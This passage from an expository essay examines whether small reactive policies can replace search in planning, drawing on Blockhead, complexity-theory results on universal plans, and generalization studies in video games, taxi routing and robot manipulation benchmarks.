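To show that the fruitcake problem is easy, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead. It solves a more general version, in which it must copy whichever stack is furthest to the right. He demonstrates it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about $10^{56}$) configurations, and reports that it acts correctly in every one. Its central circuit has 152 gates. By Ginsberg's formula, a typical function of that many configurations would need more than $10^{53}$ gates.

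The circuit can access the scene only through five *markers*, which are movable pointers to places in the image. A visual system reports whether each marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, what letter the block has, and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker a set distance, to the next object in some direction, to another marker, or to something with a given property, such as a block labeled "k". Its only physical action is to put one marked thing on top of another.

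With the markers named after their jobs, the program runs like this:

1. Place the *model* marker on any block. Walk it down until it reaches the table, then up by one block. Make it jump right until there is nothing further to the right. It is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Read the letter on that block, say "e", and place the *target* marker on another block with the same letter.
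3. Move the *top* marker to the target, walk it up until it is in empty space, and walk it back down by one. It is now on the top block of the pile that contains the target.
4. If the *top* and *target* markers coincide, nothing is on the target. Otherwise, put the top block on the table, where the *table* marker always is, and repeat step 3.
5. Put the target block at the *copy* marker, which starts on the table, and move that marker onto the block.
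6. Walk the *model* marker up by one block. If it is in empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Six blocks covering the "e" can be in 720 different orders, and Blockhead does the same thing in all of them. It never identifies the blocks, because it only has to put them on the table. Chapman blames the apparent difficulty of the problem on the usual practice of starting with a database of facts about which block is on which. Nearly all of those facts are irrelevant to the next move, but a system that represents them has to deal with every combination.

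The task is also fairly long. Unwanted blocks go directly to the table, so no block needs to move more than twice, but that can still mean dozens of moves in an order that nobody has tried. Blockhead looks for blocks only in the current scene, not in possible future scenes, so it does not search in the sense of the four-step argument.

The 152 gates don't include the visual system, and Chapman admits its internals are unrealistic. It reads the positions of the blocks from the simulator's data instead of analyzing pixels. He says an efficient parallel version is possible, and that people's visual systems probably have the same basic operations, except for recognizing letters (colors would do instead). Blockhead doesn't really repeat Nilsson's trick, because its circuit works out which block to move first by moving its markers, rather than getting the answer from a sensor. The marker operations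 would also be just as useful for many other tasks.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later gave a similar answer for universal plans. Ginsberg's count assumes that the sensors are independent, but in a world of blocks they aren't, because if A is on B, B can't be on A. Counting only the combinations that occur, Schoppers found that an average plan for $w$ states grows as $w/\log w$, which is still enormous. With $N$ blocks there are roughly $N^N$ states, since each block can be on the table or on one of the $N-1$ others. But actual universal plans for this domain grow only as $N^3$. For 45 blocks, $N^N$ is more than $10^{74}$ and $N^3$ is 91,125.

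Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule for clearing "block Y" works for any block, and the program fills in Y when it runs. Blockhead's *target* marker serves the same purpose, since one set of gates handles whichever block the marker is on.

These two cases refute premise 3 as a general claim, because they show that a policy that doesn't search can act correctly in an astronomical number of states that nobody prepared for individually. But they provide little evidence about learning. Chapman understood the problem and designed the circuit by hand, and Schoppers's planner started from a correct description of what every action does. The argument depends on whether a learner with examples from a few thousand configurations would arrive at the general rule, and neither result shows whether it would.

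### Plans as caches

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents universal plans as a compromise between time and space. A universal plan stores reactions to classes of situations, which uses memory but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers saw Ginsberg as arguing from one extreme, in which the agent uses time instead of memory, against the opposite extreme. Schoppers wanted neither extreme, but he defended using more memory.

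In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from caching reactive plans, which specify actions in only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He believed that Chapman and Schoppers also accepted this distinction. It narrows the dispute a good deal, because the counting argument is aimed at pure reactive plans.

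But Ginsberg had already explained in his original article why he didn't expect much from caches. The only relevant result he knew of was Schoppers's finding that a decision tree cut the time to look up a stored plan by some 30%. He thought lookup probably took less time than deciding what to do when no stored plan applies, and a cache doesn't help with that decision.

### Likely situations and new ones

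At the end of the same article, Ginsberg makes a concession. He doesn't dispute that designers could prepare a plan for every situation an agent has a fair chance of meeting, or even for those with only a slight chance of coming up. He claims that an agent with such a plan must either plan again when something unlikely happens or live with permanent limits that its designers set. He accepts those limits for playing a video game, but not for what he calls cognitive tasks, in which an agent can do better by thinking for longer.

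How much this concession matters depends on what counts as one contingency. If forty independent facts are each as likely to be true as false, every exact situation has a chance of less than one in a trillion, so an agent will probably never meet the same one twice and has no likely situations to prepare for. But "something is on top of the block I need" is a very likely contingency, and a single response covers it. So the concession matters a lot if situations fall into broad classes, as they do for Blockhead, and hardly at all if each one needs its own action, as Ginsberg believed of chess.

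Neither side showed which kind of problem is more common. Chapman doesn't discuss the chess example, and he calls the problem that Blockhead solves trivial. He also concedes that Pengi works only in its own domain, doesn't improve with practice and is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations". He attributes these faults to Pengi rather than to the approach, and hopes that learning new skills might fix all three. Still, he grants that many tasks require making and using plans, and that systems like Pengi are good at getting around in the world but not at solving problems.

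He also had little hope for hybrids of a planner and a reactive system, which he thought combined "the worst features of both approaches". He was speaking of planning as people understood it in 1989, but Go programs that combine a trained network with tree search have since made his view look too pessimistic.

Failing to perceive relevant facts, as Pengi does, is a bigger problem for reactive policies than the size of their circuits. A small policy can be correct in $10^{56}$ configurations and still be unable to detect the one fact that matters in a new situation. If someone glued two blocks together, Blockhead would keep trying to separate them, because its visual system can't detect glue. Search alone wouldn't fix this, because a planner would fail in the same way if its model of the world didn't include glue.

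## Are there planning problems that no small, fast policy can solve?

Ginsberg's count applies to typical functions from situations to actions, but the functions people want are not typical. Critics of reactive policies have a better argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. If a widely held assumption is true, no policy that is both small and fast can solve certain planning problems, even though those problems have short, regular descriptions.

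"Small" means that the policy's size grows no faster than some polynomial, such as $n^3$, in the size $n$ of the problem's description. "Fast" means that the time to compute each action is limited in the same way. These limits allow substantial growth but exclude exponential growth. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, whereas $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

### Easy problems, hard problems and advice

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

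- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory.
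- P/poly contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with the help of *advice*. This is a string of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself.

3SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. Its input is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", each with three parts, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is easy, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. 3SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

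P/poly matters most here because advice is a good model of training. The advice doesn't have to be computable in a reasonable time, or even at all. A trained network of polynomial size counts as advice, no matter how much data and computation went into it. So if a problem is outside P/poly, no amount of training can produce a small, fast policy that solves it.

The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of complexity classes built on P and NP. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is an $x$ with some easily checked property. One level up, it can mean deciding whether there is an $x$ such that an easily checked property holds for $x$ and every $y$. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "every", like looking one more reply ahead in a game. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems that the level below doesn't. Karp and Lipton proved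 that if P/poly contained NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, meaning that higher levels would add no new problems. Nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, so the results below depend on this or similar assumptions.

### Shortest plans in the blocks world

Jonsson and Backstrom compare their theorem with Bart Selman's 1994 theorem about stacking blocks. Selman proved that unless P/poly contains NP, some blocks-world goal has no small, fast universal plan that always produces a shortest sequence of moves.

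The word "shortest" is essential, because finding *some* plan in the blocks world is easy. Say a block is out of place if it, or any block beneath it, has to go somewhere else. The agent can put every out-of-place block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Any plan must move each of these blocks at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so it never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves.

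Finding the shortest plan is harder because blocks can obstruct each other. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its destination because the other block is on it, so one of them has to detour to the table first. Here it doesn't matter which, but in a large problem one well-chosen detour can clear several obstructions at once, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of detours.

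Selman's theorem is only a weak objection to reactive policies, because a policy that takes twice as many moves as necessary to build a tower still builds it.

### A formula inside the starting state

Jonsson and Backstrom dropped the requirement that plans be as short as possible. They consider problems described by a list of yes-or-no facts, with actions that have preconditions and change some of the facts. A universal plan must return an action the agent can carry out in the current state, but it can also report success, only when the goal has been reached, or give up. It is *complete* if it eventually reaches the goal, by a route of any length, from every state from which the goal can be reached.

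Their proof turns 3SAT into such a problem:

1. Take $n$ variables. A clause has three parts, and each part is a variable or its negation, so there are at most $(2n)^3 = 8n^3$ possible clauses. The planning problem has one fact for each possible clause ("this clause is satisfied") and two for each variable ("this variable is set to true" and "this variable is set to false").
2. The agent can set a variable to true or false, but only if the variable is still unset. It can mark a clause as satisfied once the setting of one of its variables makes the clause true. No action ever undoes anything.
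3. The goal is to have every possible clause marked. To pose a particular formula, mark in advance all the clauses that it *doesn't* contain. The facts, the actions and the goal are then the same for every formula with $n$ variables, and only the starting state differs.
4. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable, since it has to set the variables in a way that makes all the remaining clauses true.
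5. There are $8n^3 + 2n$ facts, and every action changes one of them from false to true for good. So no course of action can last longer than $8n^3 + 2n$ steps.
6. Now suppose that for every $n$ there is a small, fast and complete universal plan. To find out whether a formula is satisfiable, write it into the starting state and follow the universal plan until it reports success or gives up. This takes a polynomial number of steps, each of which takes polynomial time. If the formula is satisfiable, completeness guarantees success, and if it isn't, success is impossible.
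7. The universal plan depends on $n$ but not on the formula, so it is advice. 3SAT would then be in P/poly, and so would all of NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The argument doesn't require a long task. A formula with ten variables and twenty clauses takes at most thirty actions, because the agent sets each variable at most once and marks each clause at most once. The agent sees the entire state, and every action has a predictable effect. The task is hard because a wrong setting can make the goal unreachable, and the conflict may only appear many actions later.

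Jonsson and Backstrom also use the theorem to answer part of Schoppers's defense. They point out that his variables, which let one rule apply to any block, can't help here because the theorem covers every polynomial-size mechanism that answers in polynomial time. Variables help in the blocks world because it has regularities they can exploit.

The difficulty remains even when every task can be completed. Bäckström and Jonsson's later paper, *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2012), constructs planning problems that always have a solution. In its first action, the agent must declare a given 3SAT formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and its remaining actions must prove the declaration. To prove that the formula is satisfiable, the agent sets the variables and identifies a true literal in each clause. To prove that it is unsatisfiable, the agent goes through all $2^n$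 assignments and identifies a false clause for each one. An algorithm that could read any solvable planning problem and produce each next action in polynomial time would therefore decide 3SAT with its first action, and P would equal NP.

This is closer to the situation of a general-purpose agent, which has to start work from a description of a new task. But the example is extreme, because proving unsatisfiability for thirty variables takes more than two billion actions.

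### What happens without one of the limits

Jonsson and Backstrom also prove that every problem of this kind has a complete universal plan if the plan is allowed to be either large or slow.

Without the size limit, a designer can work out the first action of a shortest plan from every state and store these actions in a decision tree. For the formula problem with ten variables, the agent can then find its action quickly, by checking at most 8,020 facts, but the tree may have as many as $2^{8020}$ leaves.

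Without the time limit, the policy can be a planning program. At every step it finds a shortest plan from the current state, carries out the first action and discards the rest. The same program works for every problem, so it is small. It also needs only polynomial memory, since it can consider a plan one action at a time instead of storing the whole plan. But it may take exponential time to choose each action.

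The planning program has to find *shortest* plans, even though the agent only needs to reach the goal. Suppose the goal is to turn on lamp $p$, and the planner always proposes toggling an irrelevant lamp $q$ before turning on $p$. Each plan works, but an agent that carries out one action and then plans again will toggle $q$ forever. Shortest plans avoid this because each action brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

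A small, fast universal plan therefore exists whenever an algorithm can find shortest plans in polynomial time. Jonsson and Backstrom left open whether one exists when finding some plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. In the blocks world, at least, the simple method is a small, fast policy that always reaches the goal.

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström let universal plans make decisions partly at random and changed the definition of completeness to suit. They proved that small, fast and complete randomized plans exist for a restricted class of problems, even though planning in this class is PSPACE-complete. The time limit applies only to choosing each action, so such a policy may take a very large number of actions. In their experiments, neither their randomized planner nor the deterministic planner Graphplan was consistently faster.

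Trial and error can replace thinking ahead when mistakes are minor and reversible. An agent can drive back after a wrong turn, but it can't recover after setting the wrong variable in the formula problem.

### When a nearly optimal policy is enough

Real tasks usually involve chance and degrees of success. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, studied the size of optimal policies for decision problems that have random events and short descriptions. He allowed the policy to use its whole history as well as the current state.

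Liberatore's construction first generates a random formula, one piece at a time. The agent then bets on whether the formula is satisfiable, before a random assignment is drawn. With three variables, a bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 16 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of the eight assignments works, betting "satisfiable" is worth $\frac{7}{8} \times 1 + \frac{1}{8} \times 16 = 2.875$ on average, so the agent should do it. If no assignment works, that bet is worth only 1. An optimal policy has to tell these cases apart for every formula, which amounts to solving 3SAT. He concludes that such policies can't all be small unless P/poly contains NP.

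However, an agent that always bets on "unsatisfiable" does almost perfectly in this problem. The random formula for three variables has 216 clauses. Any given assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies all 216 with probability about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. The constant policy falls short of the optimum by less than one part in a hundred billion. So although the proof shows that optimal policies are large, a tiny policy may well be good enough.

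Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, closed this gap for a different family of problems. They used *Arthur–Merlin games*, conversations in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur of a claim. Arthur has only polynomial time, but he can toss coins and ask random questions. Merlin can always convince Arthur of a true claim, but whatever Merlin answers, he can convince Arthur of a false one with a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The paper relies on an earlier result that every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

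Allender and colleagues turn the game into a decision problem with a simple structure:

1. The state is everything in Arthur's memory, as a list of bits. At each step, every bit depends on only a few bits of the previous state.
2. The agent plays Merlin. It has two actions, which correspond to sending Arthur a 0 or a 1.
3. The agent earns a reward only if Arthur ends up convinced. With the reward scaled to 1, the best possible average for a true claim is 1, and for a false claim it is at most $2^{-n}$.
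4. Suppose a small circuit earned at least one hundredth of the best possible reward. To test a claim, let the circuit play a hundred games and accept the claim if Arthur is convinced even once.
5. If the claim is true, the chance of failing all hundred times is at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it is false, the chance of even one success is at most $100/2^n$.
6. A small circuit could thus separate true claims from false ones, and a standard construction removes the remaining errors and the coin tosses. All of PSPACE would then be in P/poly.

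The argument also works with any polynomial in place of the hundred. So unless P/poly contains PSPACE, which is even less likely than P/poly containing NP, there are infinitely many sizes at which no small policy achieves even that fraction of the optimum. Allender and colleagues add that the problems can be chosen so that small policies do badly in a substantial fraction of the states.

They also distinguish between a policy that is hard to find and one that doesn't exist. If a map can be colored with three colors so that neighboring regions differ, a short description of the coloring always exists, even if finding it takes a very long time. More training could help with that kind of problem, but the Arthur–Merlin problems have no small policy to find.

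These results show that approximate success does not always take little computation. But the agent in this problem must answer questions from a verifier designed to defeat anyone with limited computing power, which is not typical of real tasks. Showing that a particular real task is similar would require separate evidence.

### Simple rules with complicated values

Machine-learning researchers have asked the related question of whether an environment with simple rules also has simple *values*. A *Q-function* gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then acts well. Many learning methods estimate this function and pick the action with the highest value.

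*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) describes an example that Dong and colleagues found in 2020. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The rules consist of a constant number of straight-line pieces, but even approximating the optimal Q-function takes exponentially many.

Zhu and colleagues used a more general measure of complexity, the size of a circuit with a fixed number of layers. One of their examples amounts to a row of $n$ lamps. Each action flips any two lamps, and the agent earns a reward while all of them are off. A small circuit with a few layers can represent these rules. But the agent can turn all the lamps off only if the number of lit lamps is even, and a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponential size to determine that, so it also needs exponential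 size to represent the Q-function. Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of gap for nearly all problems in a broader class. In simulated robot tasks, their networks also approximated the rules and rewards more accurately than they approximated the optimal Q-function.

This supports learning a model of the environment, which an agent needs to search, but it is much weaker evidence against reactive policies. The lamp problem has a very simple optimal policy, which is to switch off the first two lit lamps and do nothing once all the lamps are off. The values are complicated, but the agent doesn't need them to choose an action. The obstacle also disappears if the circuit can have more layers as the row gets longer. For a thousand lamps, about ten rounds of combining them in pairs show whether the number of lit lamps is even.

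### Marking the decisions that need search

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) presents policies that can search only over the decisions that need it. Each policy is a list of rules with a few memory slots, which can hold objects such as the next box to push. An ordinary *load* rule puts an object into a slot, and the policy must succeed whichever eligible object it picks. A *choose* rule also picks an object, but only one of the candidates has to work. A program follows the rules in a simulation of the task, tries each *choose* rule's candidates in turn, backtracks when one fails, and returns the finished plan.

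The main example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. If two boxes are movable but pushing one would block the solution, a load rule over the two boxes is wrong, but a choose rule is fine.

The *choice depth* $k$ is the number of times along an execution that a choose rule has more than one candidate. If there are never more than $B$ candidates, the program has to try at most

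$$1 + B + B^2 + \dots + B^k$$

sequences of choices. With five candidates at each of ten choices, that comes to about 12 million, even if the plan has a thousand actions. The exponent is now the number of real choices, where premise 1 of the original argument had the horizon. A long task can therefore be easy if few of its decisions are risky, and a short one can be hard if most of them are.

Drexler and colleagues require policies to pass a test which guarantees that they can't run forever. They prove that any policy that passes also finishes within a polynomial number of steps. A policy without choose rules then settles in polynomial time whether a task has a plan at all, so it can't solve every solvable task in an NP-hard domain unless P equals NP. Choose rules raise this limit from P to NP. (The Towers of Hanoi is still out of reach, but only because its solutions are exponentially long.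 The short rule given earlier handles it without search, since it has no such limit on the number of moves.)

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the policies. It received a description of each domain and of how the tasks are generated, and it revised its rules when a checker found an error or when a second copy of the model produced a task on which they failed. Apart from two domains, no training task had more than 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615. On two standard benchmarks, the policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than any of three general-purpose planners. The results look different if the tasks are divided by whether the policy used choose rules:

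| Method | No choose rules (1,500 tasks) | Choose rules (390 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies | 1,486 | 223 | 1,709 |
| Levitron | 1,117 | 281 | 1,398 |
| LAMA | 1,034 | 234 | 1,268 |
| BFWS | 867 | 247 | 1,114 |

Nearly 87% of the successes involved no backtracking. In the blocks world, for instance, a policy without search solved all 120 test tasks, though Drexler and colleagues note that no general policy can find shortest plans there unless P equals NP. Where the policies used choose rules, all three planners solved more tasks than the policies. In the card game Freecell, the policy solved 10 of 30 tasks and the planners solved 28 to 30.

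The theory seems to predict fairly well where search is useful. The learned policies used choose rules in domains where deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete or harder, but not in domains where an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. But the bound on the number of attempts is often far too high. In the game Snake, successful runs involved as many as 11,530 choices, with up to 15 candidates for a choice. The policy still solved 23 of 30 tasks, against 18 for the best planner, and it could not have done so if it had needed to try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

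Search can also make up for poor perception. When Drexler and colleagues removed the features that describe relations among three or more objects, the language model added choose rules in four domains where none are necessary. Without those features, a policy could not recognize a good candidate directly, so it had to try candidates and see what happened.

These policies are much better evidence against premise 3 than Blockhead is, because nobody designed them by hand for a particular domain, and they work on tasks hundreds of times larger than those used in training. They still don't show what a learner could do with examples alone, because the language model had the exact rules of each domain and did a great deal of work before the policies acted.

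### Whether the theorems favor search

The theorems apply to any policy that does a limited amount of work per action, whatever kind of work it does. A chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead searches, because it compares alternative futures. It is also small and fast, so no program of this type can solve the formula problem in general. The results therefore favor run-time computation that can grow with the difficulty of the case over a fixed amount. They don't favor search over heuristics that get the same amount of time.

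Variable computation doesn't have to be search either. Suppose each of 300 buttons on a panel flips its own fixed set of lamps, and the task is to switch all the lamps off. There are $2^{300}$ combinations of buttons. But the order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing a button twice has no effect, so the right combination is the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. A program can solve them by eliminating the unknowns one by one, which takes around 27 million operations and never involves comparing one combination with another.

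Nobody knows a comparable method for 3SAT, however, and practical programs for it generally try out assignments. Searching through candidates may be the best method available for problems where good choices follow no pattern that a rule could use. The theorems don't prove that such problems exist, but they make it plausible.

Even then, search helps only in problems of moderate size. With ten variables, a few lines of code can check all 1,024 assignments in an instant, while a table for the formula problem would need an entry for each of up to $2^{8020}$ states. The argument for search is right about cases like this. With a hundred variables there are about $10^{30}$ assignments, and an agent that checks them one by one will run out of time in the worst case, just as a reactive policy will run out of memory. Search can still work in practice because most cases are not the worst case, but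 the regularities that make a case easy for search may also make it easy for a learned rule.

If the courier has a hundred parcels to deliver, finding the shortest route is NP-hard, but she can deliver them all by always driving to the nearest remaining address, and a wrong turn delays her by a few minutes. Search becomes valuable if a mistake is irreversible, she can't tell it from the right choice from what she can see at the time, and an adequate result isn't good enough.

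## How far does similarity to training cases carry a policy?

The theorems about small, fast policies concern the hardest problems of each size. In more ordinary tasks, a trained policy often acts correctly in states that never came up in training. The simplest explanation is that it interpolates from similar training states. Interpolation is enough when nearby states require the same action, or actions so similar that the difference does no harm.

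Keeping a van in its lane is this kind of task. The right steering angle depends mainly on the van's distance from the middle of the lane and the direction it is pointing. It changes gradually with both. Suppose an instructor records the right angle for all 100 combinations of ten distances and ten directions. Every state the van is likely to reach is close to one of these cases. If the right action changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states, copying the action from a case at distance $r$ gives an error of at most $Lr$.

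Suppose the right action depends on $d$ features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the training cases form a grid with spacing $e$. The grid contains about $(1/e)^d$ cases. With $e = 0.1$, two features require 100 cases and twenty features require $10^{20}$. An instructor who recorded one case every second would need about three trillion years for the twenty-feature grid. Halving the spacing multiplies the count by 4 for two features and by about a million for twenty. As with the keys on the grid, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features that vary, not with the horizon.

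### Which features count

The number of training cases a policy needs depends on the task's *effective dimension*, the number of features that determine the right action. A 64-by-64-pixel image with three color values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, and covering all possible images at a spacing of 0.1 would take $10^{12{,}288}$ cases. But if the color of parked cars never affects the steering, a policy that ignores it needs no extra cases for red cars.

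Symmetry helps too. The plain 10 by 10 grid needed 10,000 entries when any square could be the destination, because both the agent and the goal have two coordinates. If the policy uses only the goal's position relative to the agent, two coordinates remain and 361 entries are enough. (A mirror symmetry saves less. Treating a drift to the left as a reflected drift to the right only halves the number of cases.)

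Having few dimensions doesn't help if the right action changes abruptly between neighboring states, as Ginsberg argued about chess. A rook that reaches the far edge of the board can give checkmate if the enemy king stands there behind three of its own pawns. If one of those pawns is a square further forward, the king can escape through the gap, and the best move may be completely different. The two boards differ on only 2 of 64 squares. A representation that records whether the king has an escape square would put them far apart. So besides merging states that differ only superficially, a good representation has to separate states that look alike but need different actions.

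### Training levels in video games

To measure how many training cases a policy needs in practice, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The network that played the game received one image at a time, with the character's speed painted into a corner, and had no memory, so its policy was reactive.

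The researchers trained agents on sets of different sizes, for 256 million steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. These are the success rates for the better of their two main network designs:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
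| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels largely memorized them, while agents trained on 16,000 played new levels almost as well as those they had trained on. A good player takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, and a later version of the game allows 15 actions at each step, so there are more than $10^{117}$ possible sequences of 100 steps. The number of possible sequences is a poor guide to how much training this task requires.

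In the mazes, the agent saw only the 9 by 9 cells around it and had to remember the rest, so Cobbe and colleagues gave its network a memory. The agent had to train on 64,000 mazes to succeed on new ones as often as CoinRun agents succeeded on new levels after training on 16,000.

The same group extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones, and larger networks generalized better. In another experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order and started again from the first after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

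*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a later research competition based on Procgen. Success on new levels from a familiar generator doesn't guarantee success on levels with new content. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained models on 500 CoinRun levels and then moved them to harder ones. The standard models, which learn to reconstruct the game's images, failed to represent enemies that first appeared in the harder levels.

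### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks on a task closer to the courier's. They trained the networks on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the directions between them, such as "north" or "southwest", and the networks learned to predict the next direction. One network trained on shortest paths, another on paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets.

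The researchers tested the networks on pairs of start and destination that did not occur in training. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, which make about 21 million pairs, and the shortest-path network trained on 2.9 million routes. Still, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for new pairs were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The share of valid routes changed as follows:

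| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Training routes averaged about forty steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. Roughly a third of routes failed, so a single unexpected turn may often have been enough to cause a failure.

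A detour usually leaves the taxi at an ordinary intersection with an ordinary destination, so the state is familiar. But the network has to infer its position from the list of turns, and a list with a detour is unlike any shortest path. Random walks wander a lot, so their lists of turns are more like those with detours. The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-path network and had more training data, but this is probably not the main reason it succeeded. The network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million routes, but it also produced no valid routes at a detour rate of 50%.

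Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned a coherent map, because the streets implied by their routes included physically impossible ones. A later analysis of the random-walk network, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), supports a different explanation, that most of the network's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. The researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. The network lost track, for example, when the taxi was at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination, which describes 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in one of the tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

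The shortest-path network did lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, and the network never succeeded on their detour test. Search alone would not fix either problem, as with Blockhead and the glued blocks.

### Robots and rearranged tables

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Researchers use it to test *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the robot's next movements. The standard test repeats the training tasks with tiny changes to the objects' starting positions. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues suspected in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that this reflected "interpolation within a narrow neighborhood of the training distribution".

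The models OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once objects were displaced by more than 0.2 simulator units, and the stronger π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached to where the dressing usually was and grasped air.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 variants of the tasks for *LIBERO-Plus*, using seven kinds of change. They also took a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had scored 97.6% on the original tasks and trained it further on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes.

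| What changes | Before the varied training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven kinds | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, but the arm still needs to make the same movements. Training on many camera positions nearly eliminated the problem. Changes in starting pose were harder to fix, perhaps because they alter the movements themselves. A better representation seems to help. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, instead of fixed room coordinates. It scored 66.0% on changed starting poses, compared with 46.2% for the best model in the original comparison, but the models also differ in other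 ways.

By 2026, policies had become much better at coping with these changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus for a model with no extra training, against 96.8% on the standard tasks. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reached 80.2% with ordinary training data and 91.8% with perturbed data. Scores were much lower in a broader test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applied 22 disturbances, including blocked views, faulty sensors and delayed commands, to seven models. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 2.2% under strong blur, which is how interpolation should fail as inputs move further from the training cases. But another model kept about 68% at every level of blur.

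Unlike moving the camera, swapping the positions of two objects may change the image very little but require the arm to go somewhere else, much as moving one pawn can change the right chess move. Changing the goal in a familiar scene has the same effect. Most models are still weak on both kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scored 93.0% with reworded instructions and 71.9% with altered objects, but 18.1% with changed positions and 21.5% with changed tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) attributes such failures to policies that retrieve whole trajectories from training.

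They aren't inevitable, however. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports success rates of 45.0% for its own model and 11.0% for π0.5 on a test that combines swapped positions with redirected instructions. *RageVLA* (2026), whose training uses artificially varied data, reports 94% to 96.5% success on one suite of position swaps.

### New values, new goals and new combinations

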